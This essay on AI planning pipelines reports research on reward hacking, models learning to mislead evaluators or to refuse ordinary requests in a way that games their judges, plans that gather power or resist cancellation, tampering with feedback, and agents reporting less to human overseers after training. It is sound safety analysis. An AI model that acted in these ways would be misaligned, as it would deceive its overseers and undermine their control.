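α sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains disappear. The reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The small model's own score continues to rise past the peak, so someone who watched only that score would see steady improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A larger language model wrote better answers to begin with, but the reward for its answers peaked at almost the same pressure.

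The independent normal errors of the first example can't produce a fall, so something else must have caused it. Gao and colleagues interpret their results with a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who divide Goodhart's law into four variants:

- Regressional: selection picks up random error along with value, as in the example of the 1,000 plans.
- Extremal: the selected options are so unusual that a rule which held for ordinary ones fails. Longer answers may be better up to a point and then become tedious.
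- Causal: the measure relies on something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- Adversarial: the system that produces the options manipulates the measure.

They attributed the fall mainly to the extremal variant. They thought their models were too weak for the adversarial one, and warned that their formula might not hold for stronger models.

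### Blind spots

Noise in the evaluations makes the director overestimate the winning plan, though that plan is still better than most. The winner can be worse than an average plan if the evaluators have a blind spot, meaning a feature they misjudge in the same way every time.

Suppose one plan in a thousand counts expired stock as usable supplies. The evaluators check the totals but not the dates, so such a plan looks cheap, safe and legal and always ranks first. The wards later run short, and the plan's true value is −3. All the other plans are as in the first example.

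| Number of plans | Chance that a flawed plan wins | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 60 | 6% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | −3.0 |

True value rises and then falls, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though the evaluators are equally good in every row of the table. At 60 plans a quarter, a flawed plan would win about once in seventeen quarters, so the director could easily run the pipeline for several years without seeing one win. Asking the same evaluators to rescore the plans wouldn't help, because they would overlook the dates again.

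Best-of-n does not always become harmful as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible curves: true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. It calls the peak of a rise-and-fall curve the "hacking threshold". "Reward hacking" means raising a measured score without achieving what the score stands for. The curve depends on the task. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports reward hacking on some datasets and none on others. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as n grew under ordinary best-of-n. It kept improving when the researchers applied pessimism, which means marking down options whose value is uncertain.

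A larger repetition of the 2022 study connects the peak to how much data the evaluators were trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of n answers to each of 128 new questions, with n as high as 8,192. The true gain at the best n grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted nearly as well as √(log M), but a straight line fitted badly.

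Their theory treats selection as picking from normally distributed options with limited information about which is better. The expected gain is then at most about

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

where σ is the spread of true value, K is the selection pressure in nats, and pM is the number of comparisons that bear on the question. Once K exceeds log(pM), more selection can't add real value. More evidence does raise the ceiling, but very slowly. To double the ceiling set by 100 relevant comparisons, the evaluators would need about 100 million.

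The hospital group gets one real outcome per quarter, so on this theory its records justify only very mild selection. The theory is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that evaluators learn about quality only from the comparisons. A language model that rates purchasing plans already has a good deal of general information about suppliers from its training, though this won't reveal that this particular warehouse is full of expired stock.

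### AI judges under pressure

A pipeline is more likely to use a language model with a scoring prompt as its judge than a specially trained reward model. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested prompted judges using only best-of-n, with no training. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and then judged its own programs without seeing a correct solution. Hidden tests showed which programs worked.

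With one program per problem, the share of programs that the judge passed was 0.20 higher than the share that worked. When Zhou selected the program that the judge rated highest out of 16, the judge passed a much larger share, but the share that worked rose only from 0.27 to 0.29, so the gap grew to 0.588. A judge nearly five times larger narrowed the gap only to 0.378.

The gap can't be larger than the share of selected answers that are wrong, so a pipeline whose proposers usually write sound plans is at less risk. In Zhou's related training experiments, the gap was small on mathematics problems when the model could reason at length before answering, and absent on a set of factual questions that it mostly answered correctly. The risk is higher when the proposers are often wrong and the evaluators can't easily tell, which is probably the case for most plans that no one has tried before.

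### Plans shaped to persuade

In the expired-stock example, one plan in a thousand is flawed, however often the pipeline runs. That share can rise if the proposers learn what the evaluators approve, through training, a tuned prompt or a log. They can then write more plans like the approved ones, including those that were approved because they misled the evaluators. More selection within a quarter makes a persuasive flaw more likely to win, while feedback makes such flaws more common in the next quarter's plans.

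The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to score highly on a stand-in for human approval. Wen and colleagues trained one model this way to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then asked 35 people recruited online and 10 engineering and computing students to judge the outputs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program, and paid them more for judging correctly.

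Training raised human approval by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the question task, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 points on the programming task, but accuracy hardly changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the question task, and by 18.3 points in programming. Wen and colleagues report that the trained models fabricated or selectively quoted evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tend to run.

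Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found what they describe as major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but the 2024 figures are no longer good evidence of how strong that effect is in ordinary training.

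*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that the share of a model's responses with a perfect rating rose by 48% after RLHF, to over 80%. In a test about marketplace products, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a strong model as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained language models to score well with those judges. When the judges gave scores without reasoning, every model eventually earned near-perfect scores from its own judge while the strong model's ratings of it fell. Larger judges only delayed this. When the judges reasoned at length before scoring, the strong model's ratings rose too, but the researchers read the outputs and found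 that one model had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that made it look correct. The trick also worked on a second judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred this small model's creative writing to a much stronger model's about 90% of the time.

An automatic loop can find such weaknesses without retraining any model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly modified an AI agent and kept the versions a judge preferred. The judge was sensitive to certain keywords. Although nothing in the record of past changes showed this, the process found it, and changes in phrasing raised the agent's score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score alone would not distinguish this from a real improvement.

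### More evaluators and more revision

A natural reply is that a pipeline doesn't rely on one evaluator or one attempt.

Using several evaluators works very well against noise. In the earlier example with an error of standard deviation 2, averaging three evaluators with independent errors lowers the winner's score from 7.2 to 5.0 and raises its true value from 1.4 to 2.1. Extra evaluators help with a blind spot only if at least one of them catches what the others miss. Zhou tested a panel of three judges from different model families that accepted an answer only if all three agreed. The panel accepted 44% of a model's wrong answers before Zhou trained the model to score well with its own judge, and 55% afterward. How independent a pipeline's roles are depends largely on how much its evaluators' errors overlap.

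Changing how a judge works helped more than adding judges. In one test on school mathematics, a judge that Zhou had told to recompute each answer still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging, it accepted 1.2%. This rule requires a judge that can solve the problem itself. In the programming experiment, it reduced a larger judge's gap from 0.378 to 0.227 but made the smallest judge slightly worse. The rule also suits problems with a single correct answer, which a purchasing plan doesn't have. A cost evaluator could still estimate what a quarter's dialysis supplies ought to cost before it reads the plans.

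Revision helps if it brings in new information. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of periodically collecting new human ratings and training a new reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same amount of optimization into k rounds raises the final true reward by an amount proportional to log k. Retraining does not reduce the regressional part of the problem, because each new set of ratings contains new noise.

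When proposers revise a plan using only the evaluators' reactions, they get another chance to adapt to what the evaluators like. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking models "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of their answers, although the question contains no information about the problem. A proposer with this habit might drop a sound plan because the safety evaluator asked a neutral question about it. The director would then see the two agree and could think an error had been corrected.

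Persuasion is less harmful when an opponent argues back. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) has prompts compete in debates in front of a judge who hasn't read the story under discussion, keeps the more persuasive half and rewrites them for the next round. It cites earlier evidence that training debaters to be persuasive helps judges find the truth. This makes sense if each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims. Most of the experiments above had no opponent. A pipeline could add one by rewarding a second proposer with approval for every real flaw it finds in the leading plan.

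### Does the pipeline have a goal of being approved?

An observer might predict the hospital pipeline's plans very well by assuming that it was trying to please its evaluators. When approval and the wards' needs conflict, the observer would predict better this way than by assuming that the pipeline was trying to supply the wards. The pipeline could also pass a version of the causal test. If the safety evaluator began to favour plans with long risk sections, the plans selected this quarter would have longer risk sections, even though the proposers wrote the same mix of plans as before. If the wards' needs changed but the ratings didn't, the same plans would be selected.

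None of this requires a component that seeks approval. Zhou's programming experiment is the clearest evidence, because the same model wrote the programs whether the judge chose from one or from sixteen. Selection didn't change the model's goals, if it had any. The selected programs were much better at passing review but hardly any better at working, and that difference came entirely from the ranking.

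But an apparent goal of this kind is only a weak form of agency. In one-shot selection, the goal is just the evaluators' ratings and the rule for ranking plans. If the director replaces the evaluators, the goal changes with the next batch, and nothing in the pipeline acts to keep the old ones. She would have more reason to worry if plans kept misleading each new set of evaluators in new ways. Success against a new judge may only mean that it has the same weakness as the old one, which could be why the trick that Liu and colleagues' model learned from one judge also worked on another.

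## Would careful evaluators still favour plans that gather power?

Better evaluators would stop plans from winning by mistake, but they wouldn't rule out every dangerous plan. Suppose the hospital group's evaluators judge each plan accurately. A plan that takes control of suppliers, stock and money may still come first, because that control actually makes the plan more likely to work.

This is instrumental convergence applied to plans. In his 2012 statement of the thesis, Bostrom starts from the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad's bank example showed why this inference can fail for an agent that cares about several things, but the inference holds for a pipeline that ranks plans only by their chance of success, even if none of its components wants power.

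### From tool AI to dangerous plans

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed "tool AI", software that produces answers on request and has no aims of its own. He thought such software would be less safe than it seemed once it searched for solutions in ways its programmers hadn't specified. It might find a solution that met the stated criterion by means nobody wanted, or manage its own search so cleverly that it began to behave like an agent. *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, summarises his argument as the claim that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. It also records the objection that someone who runs an ordinary constraint solver can be pretty sure no agent will emerge inside it. The objection is reasonable, but the solver could still produce a harmful solution without any agent emerging.

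Bostrom had a related worry about oracles, systems that only answer questions. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists among his points that changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer. In the hospital group, deliveries are easier to predict when the supplier is bound by contract, so an evaluator who rightly rewards predictable deliveries will also tend to reward control over suppliers.

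*Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical superintelligent tool that returns a long list of plans, most of them variations on killing or lobotomising everyone. The good plans might not be on the list. Its users could still see from the list what had gone wrong and adjust the tool.

In exchanges with Richard Ngo in late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this kind of reasoning to systems that propose plans for people to carry out. He didn't think leaving execution to people was a significant improvement if the plans were powerful enough to save the world. Weaker plans might be harmless, but they wouldn't achieve that goal. If he is right, an open agency pipeline gains little from separating planners from executors, at least on the most ambitious tasks.

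*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* presents the argument by paraphrasing a conversation with John Wentworth. He imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He expects most plans that might work to involve acquiring resources. He also expects most of those to acquire them in ways hostile to human values, because human values are complex and most plans won't respect them by chance.

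Rob Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, made the boldest version of the claim. Take a random plan from all the plans anyone could write down, with a weighting for length. Suppose you know only that it would achieve something far beyond present human abilities, such as inventing fast-running whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a brain on a computer). Bensinger thinks that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. He gives three reasons:

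- Success on so hard a task usually requires knowledge and technology that would also make many other dangerous things possible.
- A plan is likelier to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes potential threats.
- People are potential threats, since they could build a rival AI, and their bodies, food, air and sunlight are resources.

Bensinger locates the danger "in the task itself" and considers it a misconception to attribute it to something murky about agents. He admits that a random plan is not a particularly good model of what machine learning produces, but he claims that current methods lead to systems more like random plan-finders than like brilliant humans.

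Ngo replied to the cancer argument by substituting other tasks. The argument has the same structure whether the task is to beat a chess grandmaster, prove the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), found a billion-dollar company or take over the galaxy. It clearly fails for chess, and Ngo was willing to concede that it holds for taking over the galaxy. He wanted to know why curing cancer should be treated like taking over the galaxy rather than like chess. Someone in the same discussion suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Hospital purchasing is hard to classify by that standard because it is fairly easy but hardly isolated at all.

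### A lean plan and a secure one

Suppose that three independent disruptions threaten next quarter's supplies, each with a probability of 0.1: a manufacturer runs short, transport workers strike, or a regulator recalls a product. A lean plan buys what the wards need and nothing more. It fails if any of the three happens, so it succeeds with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

A second plan also builds up reserves, binds suppliers to sell only to the hospital group, and buys the group its own warehouse. It survives the shortage and the strike and fails only if there is a recall, so it succeeds with probability 0.9.

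The cost evaluator favours a plan that is likely to succeed because emergency orders are expensive, the safety evaluator because patients on dialysis depend on supplies, and the legal evaluator because the group has a duty to supply its wards. Their aims differ, but all three rank the second plan higher. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, an evaluator will prefer the lean plan only if it subtracts more than 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171 from the second plan's score for the control that plan adds. This penalty must grow with the stakes, so if success is worth ten times as much, it must exceed 1.71.

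The charge has to rise, too, as more things can go wrong. Suppose that a secure plan always survives every disruption but one:

| Possible disruptions | Lean plan succeeds | Secure plan succeeds | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

This partly answers Ngo. The example has no sharp line between safe and dangerous tasks, but avoiding power hurts a plan's performance more as the task gets harder. The example also assumes that gaining control is the only way to protect a plan, which is often false. For instance, a group can guard against a shortage by buying from two vendors without controlling either.

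The director changing her mind can also count as a disruption. Suppose there is a further 0.1 chance that she cancels the plan halfway through, and the evaluators count a cancelled plan as a failure. The secure plan's chance of success then falls from 0.9 to 0.81. If someone adds exit penalties so heavy that she would never cancel, the chance returns to 0.9. Accurate evaluators would then favour the version that resists correction, even though nobody asked for resistance and no component had it as a goal.

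The evaluators can fix this by scoring each plan on its chance of success *assuming that the director lets it run*. Both versions then score 0.9, and the exit penalties no longer give a plan an advantage. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent has any reason to protect its goals, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. Whoever is right, the hospital pipeline could protect its goals just because of how it counts cancellations.

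### Most goals or most plans?

Alex Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, thinks that the argument about plans conflates two claims. The first is instrumental convergence, the claim that most *goals* give a system reason to take similar actions, such as seeking power. The second, which Turner calls "success-conditioned convergence", is that most *plans* that achieve some hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. The three evaluators who agree on the secure plan illustrate instrumental convergence, and Bensinger's random plan illustrates success-conditioned convergence.

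Turner argues that both claims depend on how a system selects its plans. He calls this the system's "psychology", meaning anything that affects how it computes its next action. Any claim about what most successful plans are like requires a probability distribution over plans. Bensinger weights plans by length, but an AI averse to lying would choose different plans from one that hated people.

The hospital's two plans show how much the selection rule matters. Suppose the proposers write 99 lean plans for every secure one. If the group could somehow keep all the plans that would succeed and discard the rest, the secure share of those it kept would be

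(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.729) = 0.012

Nearly 99% of the successful plans would be lean. But if the software ranks the plans by chance of success, a secure plan ranks first whenever the batch contains one. The plans and the risks to supply are the same in both cases.

According to Turner, people who place the danger in the task assume the ranking rule, under which a system picks whichever plan is most likely to succeed. A system with a correct safety constraint would pick the best safe plan and succeed somewhat less often. This drop in the chance of success is the "alignment tax", which is 0.171 for the hospital if the secure plan counts as unsafe. The size of the drop depends on facts about the world, but the system accepts it only if its selection rule excludes unsafe plans. Attempting a task that can't succeed safely is dangerous under any selection rule, but if safe plans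 are easy to find, all of the danger comes from the rule.

In practice, the tax also depends on which plans the proposers think of. If one of them suggests splitting the orders between vendors and sharing a regional stockpile with other hospitals, and that plan has a 0.88 probability of success, the tax drops to 0.02.

A commenter on Turner's post objected with an example from physics. If you slide shut a door between two containers of gas, you will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are that lopsided. In principle, you could succeed by tracking the particles and working the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction. But "there are very few such arrangements" is still a good first explanation of why you will fail. The commenter suggested that "most programs that would achieve this also kill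 everyone" might be a good first explanation in the same way, but claimed only that Turner hadn't shown that the two cases differ.

Turner answered that, whatever is true of programs, it is wrong to blame the space of programs *rather than* the way people generate a distribution over them. He added that selection matters more for some tasks than for others, depending on the tax. The commenter agreed that the distribution is at fault but thought it might still be fair to blame the space if one takes a simple distribution for granted.

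Turner seems right about the logic, and the commenter about what to expect from a system that nobody has designed carefully. The gas is a poor model of a pipeline, though, because evaluators choose which plans get through. They can hold back plans that gather control if they recognise them and their instructions tell them to. If they are instructed to judge only the chance of success, they will favour those plans instead. Turner himself allows for the conjecture that optimizing hard for success will by default lead systems to choose dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them.

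### The theorem on retargetable decision-makers

Turner had earlier tried to prove that most goals favour power. Thorstad explains the first version, which Turner and colleagues published in 2021. An agent can shut down for good, or it can enter one of two rooms, each with several states to move between. Suppose its goal gives the highest reward to being shut down. Swap that reward with the reward for a state in one of the rooms, and the agent should go into the room instead. The rooms contain more states than shutdown does, so at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour a room as favour shutting down. Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in state *s* as

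Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, R(s) is the reward for being in *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over the goals the agent might have, so power is roughly the agent's average ability to achieve those goals.

That version concerned agents that choose perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops this requirement. Its decision-maker takes a parameter, such as a goal, and its choice leads to an outcome either in set A or in a larger set B. It is retargetable from A to B if, whenever some setting of the parameter makes it favour A, a rearrangement of the settings makes it favour B instead. In one example with six settings, setting 1 leads to A and the other five lead to B, so swapping 1 with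 any of the others redirects the choice. The theorem generalises this: a retargetable decision-maker ends up in the larger set for most settings of its parameter. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a dead player can do nothing further and a live one has many options, so most settings keep the player alive. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), finds the same tendency in decision-makers that range from optimal to random.

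The theorem doesn't apply to every decision-maker. Turner and Tadepalli describe a "stubborn" one that picks A at every parameter setting, so no setting will make it seek power.

A pipeline's prompt corresponds to the parameter in the theorem. Suppose the secure plan leaves five supply arrangements open for next year and the lean plan leaves only one. A pipeline that picks whichever plan leads to the arrangement its prompt favours will choose the secure plan for five of the six possible arrangements. This is a difficulty for Drexler's case, which counts people's ability to redirect a proposer with a new prompt as a safety advantage, because the theorem requires the same flexibility. A designer can keep both the safety and the flexibility by letting prompts change everything except how the pipeline treats control, for instance by banning warehouse purchases under every prompt.

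One of Thorstad's objections to the 2021 version is that an agent's behaviour under most rearrangements of its goal tells us little about what it will do with the goal it has. This applies to the hospital too, because its director writes prompts about gloves and dialysis filters rather than drawing prompts at random. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that an agent would favour going there under most goals. Either Dreamland is an easy way to neutralise dangerous agents, or a sensible agent would see that it is much like being shut down, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

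Even if an agent tends to keep its options open, showing that it would take power from people requires a separate argument. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to examine what follows if an agent's desires are random. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but thinks disempowering humans might close some off because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Similarly, a hospital group that drove its rivals out of business might have nobody to borrow supplies from in an emergency.

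Turner later added a warning to one of his early posts, *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*. He now considers it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals, because reward shapes a system's internal workings during training and needn't become what the system aims at. This weakens the 2021 theorem as a prediction about trained models, but less so as a prediction about the ranking step of a pipeline, where ordinary software does choose the plan with the highest score.

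### When the secure plan wins

Which plan a pipeline chooses depends on the distribution of plans its proposers write and the rule its evaluators apply. A power-gathering plan wins only if the proposers write one and the evaluators' rule ranks it above every other plan in the batch.

Experiments on single agents suggest that some models would supply such plans much more often than others. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models tasks at a computer terminal in which breaking an instruction would help with certain goals. It varied the monitoring, the stakes, the clarity of the instructions and whether an honest route was open. Over 1,680 trials, most of the models occasionally broke instructions in this way, but two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases and three tasks for 84.9%. *SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) made models the administrators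 of a simulated Linux system and estimated that between 0 and about 5% of each model's behaviour was power-seeking. Its method detected power-seeking every time when models were explicitly prompted to seek power. Other failures, including resistance to changes of goal, were more pronounced.

These rates are low for a single agent, but an evaluator choosing from many plans can still select a rare one. If 1% of a proposer's plans gathered control, and the plans were independent, a batch of 30 would contain at least one such plan 26% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 almost always would. At 5%, the figure for 30 plans is 79%. The true rate for purchasing plans could be higher still, because *Instrumental Choices* tested for broken instructions and the secure plan breaks none. A prudent human manager might well have proposed it.

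On the evaluators' side, accuracy makes matters worse if the rule rewards only success. Suppose each rating carries a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The secure plan then beats a single lean plan 89% of the time. Without the errors it always does. What protects the hospital is a rule that counts control as a cost or forbids it:

| Rule | Result with three disruptions | Main weakness |
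|---|---|---|
| A budget that covers protection against only one disruption | The best affordable plan succeeds with probability 0.81 | Some control costs almost nothing now, such as an option to buy later |
| A scope limit that bans warehouses, large reserves and exclusive contracts | The lean plan wins, with probability 0.729 | Other terms may give the same control |
| A penalty of 0.2 for added control | The lean plan wins, by 0.729 to 0.7 | With ten disruptions, the secure plan wins despite the penalty |

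A scope limit keeps working when the stakes rise, because it applies however much reliability a plan would gain by exceeding it. A penalty for adding control is more flexible, but it has to be large enough for the hardest task the pipeline will handle, and someone has to work out how much control each plan adds. Budgets are the easiest to enforce, and they work best when they cover commitments as well as cash.

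The director can see these rules and their drawbacks, which would be much harder with a single model that weighed control against success internally. In about one of every six quarters, the scope limit will leave the wards short of supplies that the plan she ruled out would have provided. After the second or third such quarter, somebody will propose lifting the ban on warehouses, and they will have a good case if supplying the wards is the only consideration.

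## What changes when the roles are trained on approval or on results?

A ban on warehouses limits what the hospital's proposers may suggest, but it doesn't change what they have learned to aim for. So far the pipeline's models have stayed fixed while software and people chose among their outputs. A group with several years of records could also use those records to train its models. The director can read and delete entries in the log, but can't do the same with what a model learns this way, because it is stored in the model's parameters. If every role learns from the same results, training can also link roles that the design keeps separate.

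### One reward for every role

Suppose that each quarter the proposer writes a plan p, the evaluator gives a verdict v and the executor takes an action x. The probability of that whole record is

P(p, v, x) = P(p) × P(v | p) × P(x | p, v)

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning adjusts the log-probability of whatever the models wrote, in proportion to the reward R that followed. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

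R × log P(p, v, x) = R × log P(p) + R × log P(v | p) + R × log P(x | p, v)

If all three roles receive the same R, training each on its own term gives the same updates as training one policy that writes the plan, the verdict and the order in turn. The messages between the roles become that policy's internal notes, and the verdict becomes another action that can raise R. This is true even if the roles have separate parameters. They can still have different information, since an executor sees only the files it is sent, but training fits them all to one objective.

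*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model in roughly this way. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, which are copies of the same model with different prompts. They talk on a shared message board, and one collective reward applies to everything they write. On a set of olympiad proof problems, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% as an organisation. Across 16 benchmarks, the average gain was only 3.6 points, and a single agent that could write as much text as the whole organisation recovered about four-fifths of the gain. The organisation had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar scores in an estimated third of the time.

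Under the shared reward, the share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67% during training, presumably because uncaught errors lowered every agent's reward. Reports to people outside the organisation, however, became less common. In one scenario, other agents pressed the model's copies to join a cyberattack. No copy ever joined, but the share of runs in which one alerted the humans in charge fell from 77% early in training to between 0 and 3% in the later stages. Reports also almost vanished in a scenario about taking control from a human committee. In a third, about a doctored safety report, they fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reports fell because training didn't reward them, though their experiments don't isolate the cause, and each figure comes from only 30 runs.

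The shared reward also did not make the agents loyal to whatever group they were in. In a stag hunt, a game in which everyone gains if enough players take a risk together, the share who took the risk fell from 98% to 56% over training. Fitting the roles to one objective made them work as a unit on the training tasks, but it did not give them a common goal that they pursued in every setting.

### A separate reward for the evaluator

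A shared reward trains an evaluator especially poorly. *MarsRL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a solver answers a mathematics problem, a verifier looks for errors and a corrector revises the answer. If the solver is right, the verifier wrongly objects and the corrector still returns a right answer, a reward for the final answer would reinforce the false objection. *MarsRL* instead rewards the verifier only for judging correctly, which can be checked against a reference answer.

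Before training, the three roles together scored 85.6% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, slightly worse than the solver alone at 86.5%. After training, they scored 93.3%. The trained verifier and corrector also raised the score of a different developer's solver, DeepSeek V3.1, from 86.2% to 91.2%, so they had not just adapted to the solver they were trained with. Most of the desired benefits of training the roles together therefore seem achievable without a common reward, at least where the right answer is known.

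If roles share a model, training one can change another even when their rewards are separate. When Liu and colleagues trained only on the verifier's and corrector's work, the solver improved to 90.4%, more than the 89.5% it reached when they trained only on its own. The improvement passed between roles through the shared parameters, and undesirable behavior could presumably spread the same way.

Other recent systems vary in how closely they tie the checker to the result. *UnifiedPlayers* (2026) gives planning, execution and evaluation separate parameters and separate rewards, but bases all the rewards on the same executable checks. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), the judge learns to predict whether a planning program will accept a specification, and training penalises it for confidently passing a bad one. But the judge's score also forms part of the planner's reward. *Stronger-MAS*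 (2025) mixes a team reward with rewards for each role. The inspector in *MRC-MMAgent* (2026) judges independently, without access to the correct answer, but its training is not independent because its decisions are scored by how the whole attempt turned out.

A purchasing plan has no reference answer, so the hospital group could instead pay auditors to examine a sample of past plans, including rejected ones, and train the evaluators on the audits while the proposers learn from approval. It would also help to use a different family of models for the evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) warns that a verifier from the same family as the model it checks can drift along with it until its rewards carry no information. The survey found only one remedy, mixing model families, and describes it as brittle.

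### Why tools tend to become agents

This separation takes time and money, and Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, partly on economic grounds, that people will be under constant pressure to give it up. If the director's reading takes ten days of a twenty-day planning cycle, even infinitely fast models can only halve the cycle, so as the models improve, the group gains more by removing her. He gives the example of chess contests in which each team combined people and programs. At first the people chose most of the moves, then they picked among the programs' suggestions, and eventually many games were decided by human mistakes as trivial as a misclick.

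Branwen thinks the stronger reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run learns more with fewer resources. For instance, a purchasing model that can place a small trial order learns about a new vendor sooner than one that waits for somebody else to try it. He also gives a short proof that, with enough data, the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, and with enough data it can learn when to do that.

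The proof is valid, but it covers only performance on whatever score the designers use, and Goodhart's law applies to that score too.

Drexler replies that complex tasks reward division of labour, since an organisation can improve or replace one specialist without rebuilding the rest. The organisations that Zarov and colleagues trained partly support him. In software projects, lead engineers grew from about 1% to 11% of the agents hired, and verifiers also became more common. However, training penalised organisations that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so it partly imposed the division. Every specialist was also the same model, learning from the same reward. Specialists can divide the labour while sharing an objective, so Drexler could be right about efficiency and Branwen could still be right about where the pressure leads.

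### Approval instead of results

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to build a useful agent without giving it a goal about outcomes. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, such an agent picks whichever action its human operator would consider good on reflection. Judging the next action is easier for the operator than specifying what the whole future should be like. A proposer that learns only from evaluators' ratings of its plans, and never from the invoices, is a simple version of such an agent. It may still learn to write plans that mislead the evaluators, which is a risk with any selection by approval.

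It may also learn to interfere with the ratings. Suppose an ordinary order deserves a rating of 1, while another plan deserves 0 but, once carried out, corrupts a spreadsheet so that the next rating recorded is 10 points too high. If the rating is recorded after the plan takes effect, the ordinary order gets 1 and the corrupting plan gets 10. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) removes the corrupting plan's advantage by having the system draw two actions independently, carry out one, and learn only from the rating of the other. If the system corrupts the spreadsheet half the time, both ratings rise by 5 on average, to 6 for the ordinary order and 5 for the corrupting plan, so the ordinary order still gets the higher rating.

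In a 3D simulation, standard algorithms learned to tamper with their feedback, while the decoupled algorithms avoided tampering and still performed well. The guarantee assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount, but Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't. The guarantee would not cover a plan that raised only the ratings of similar plans.

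### Learning one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deal with tricks that take several steps, where an early step earns nothing by itself but sets up a later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning values a step by its own reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with a person's or another model's judgement:

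value of a step = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of its later usefulness

The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

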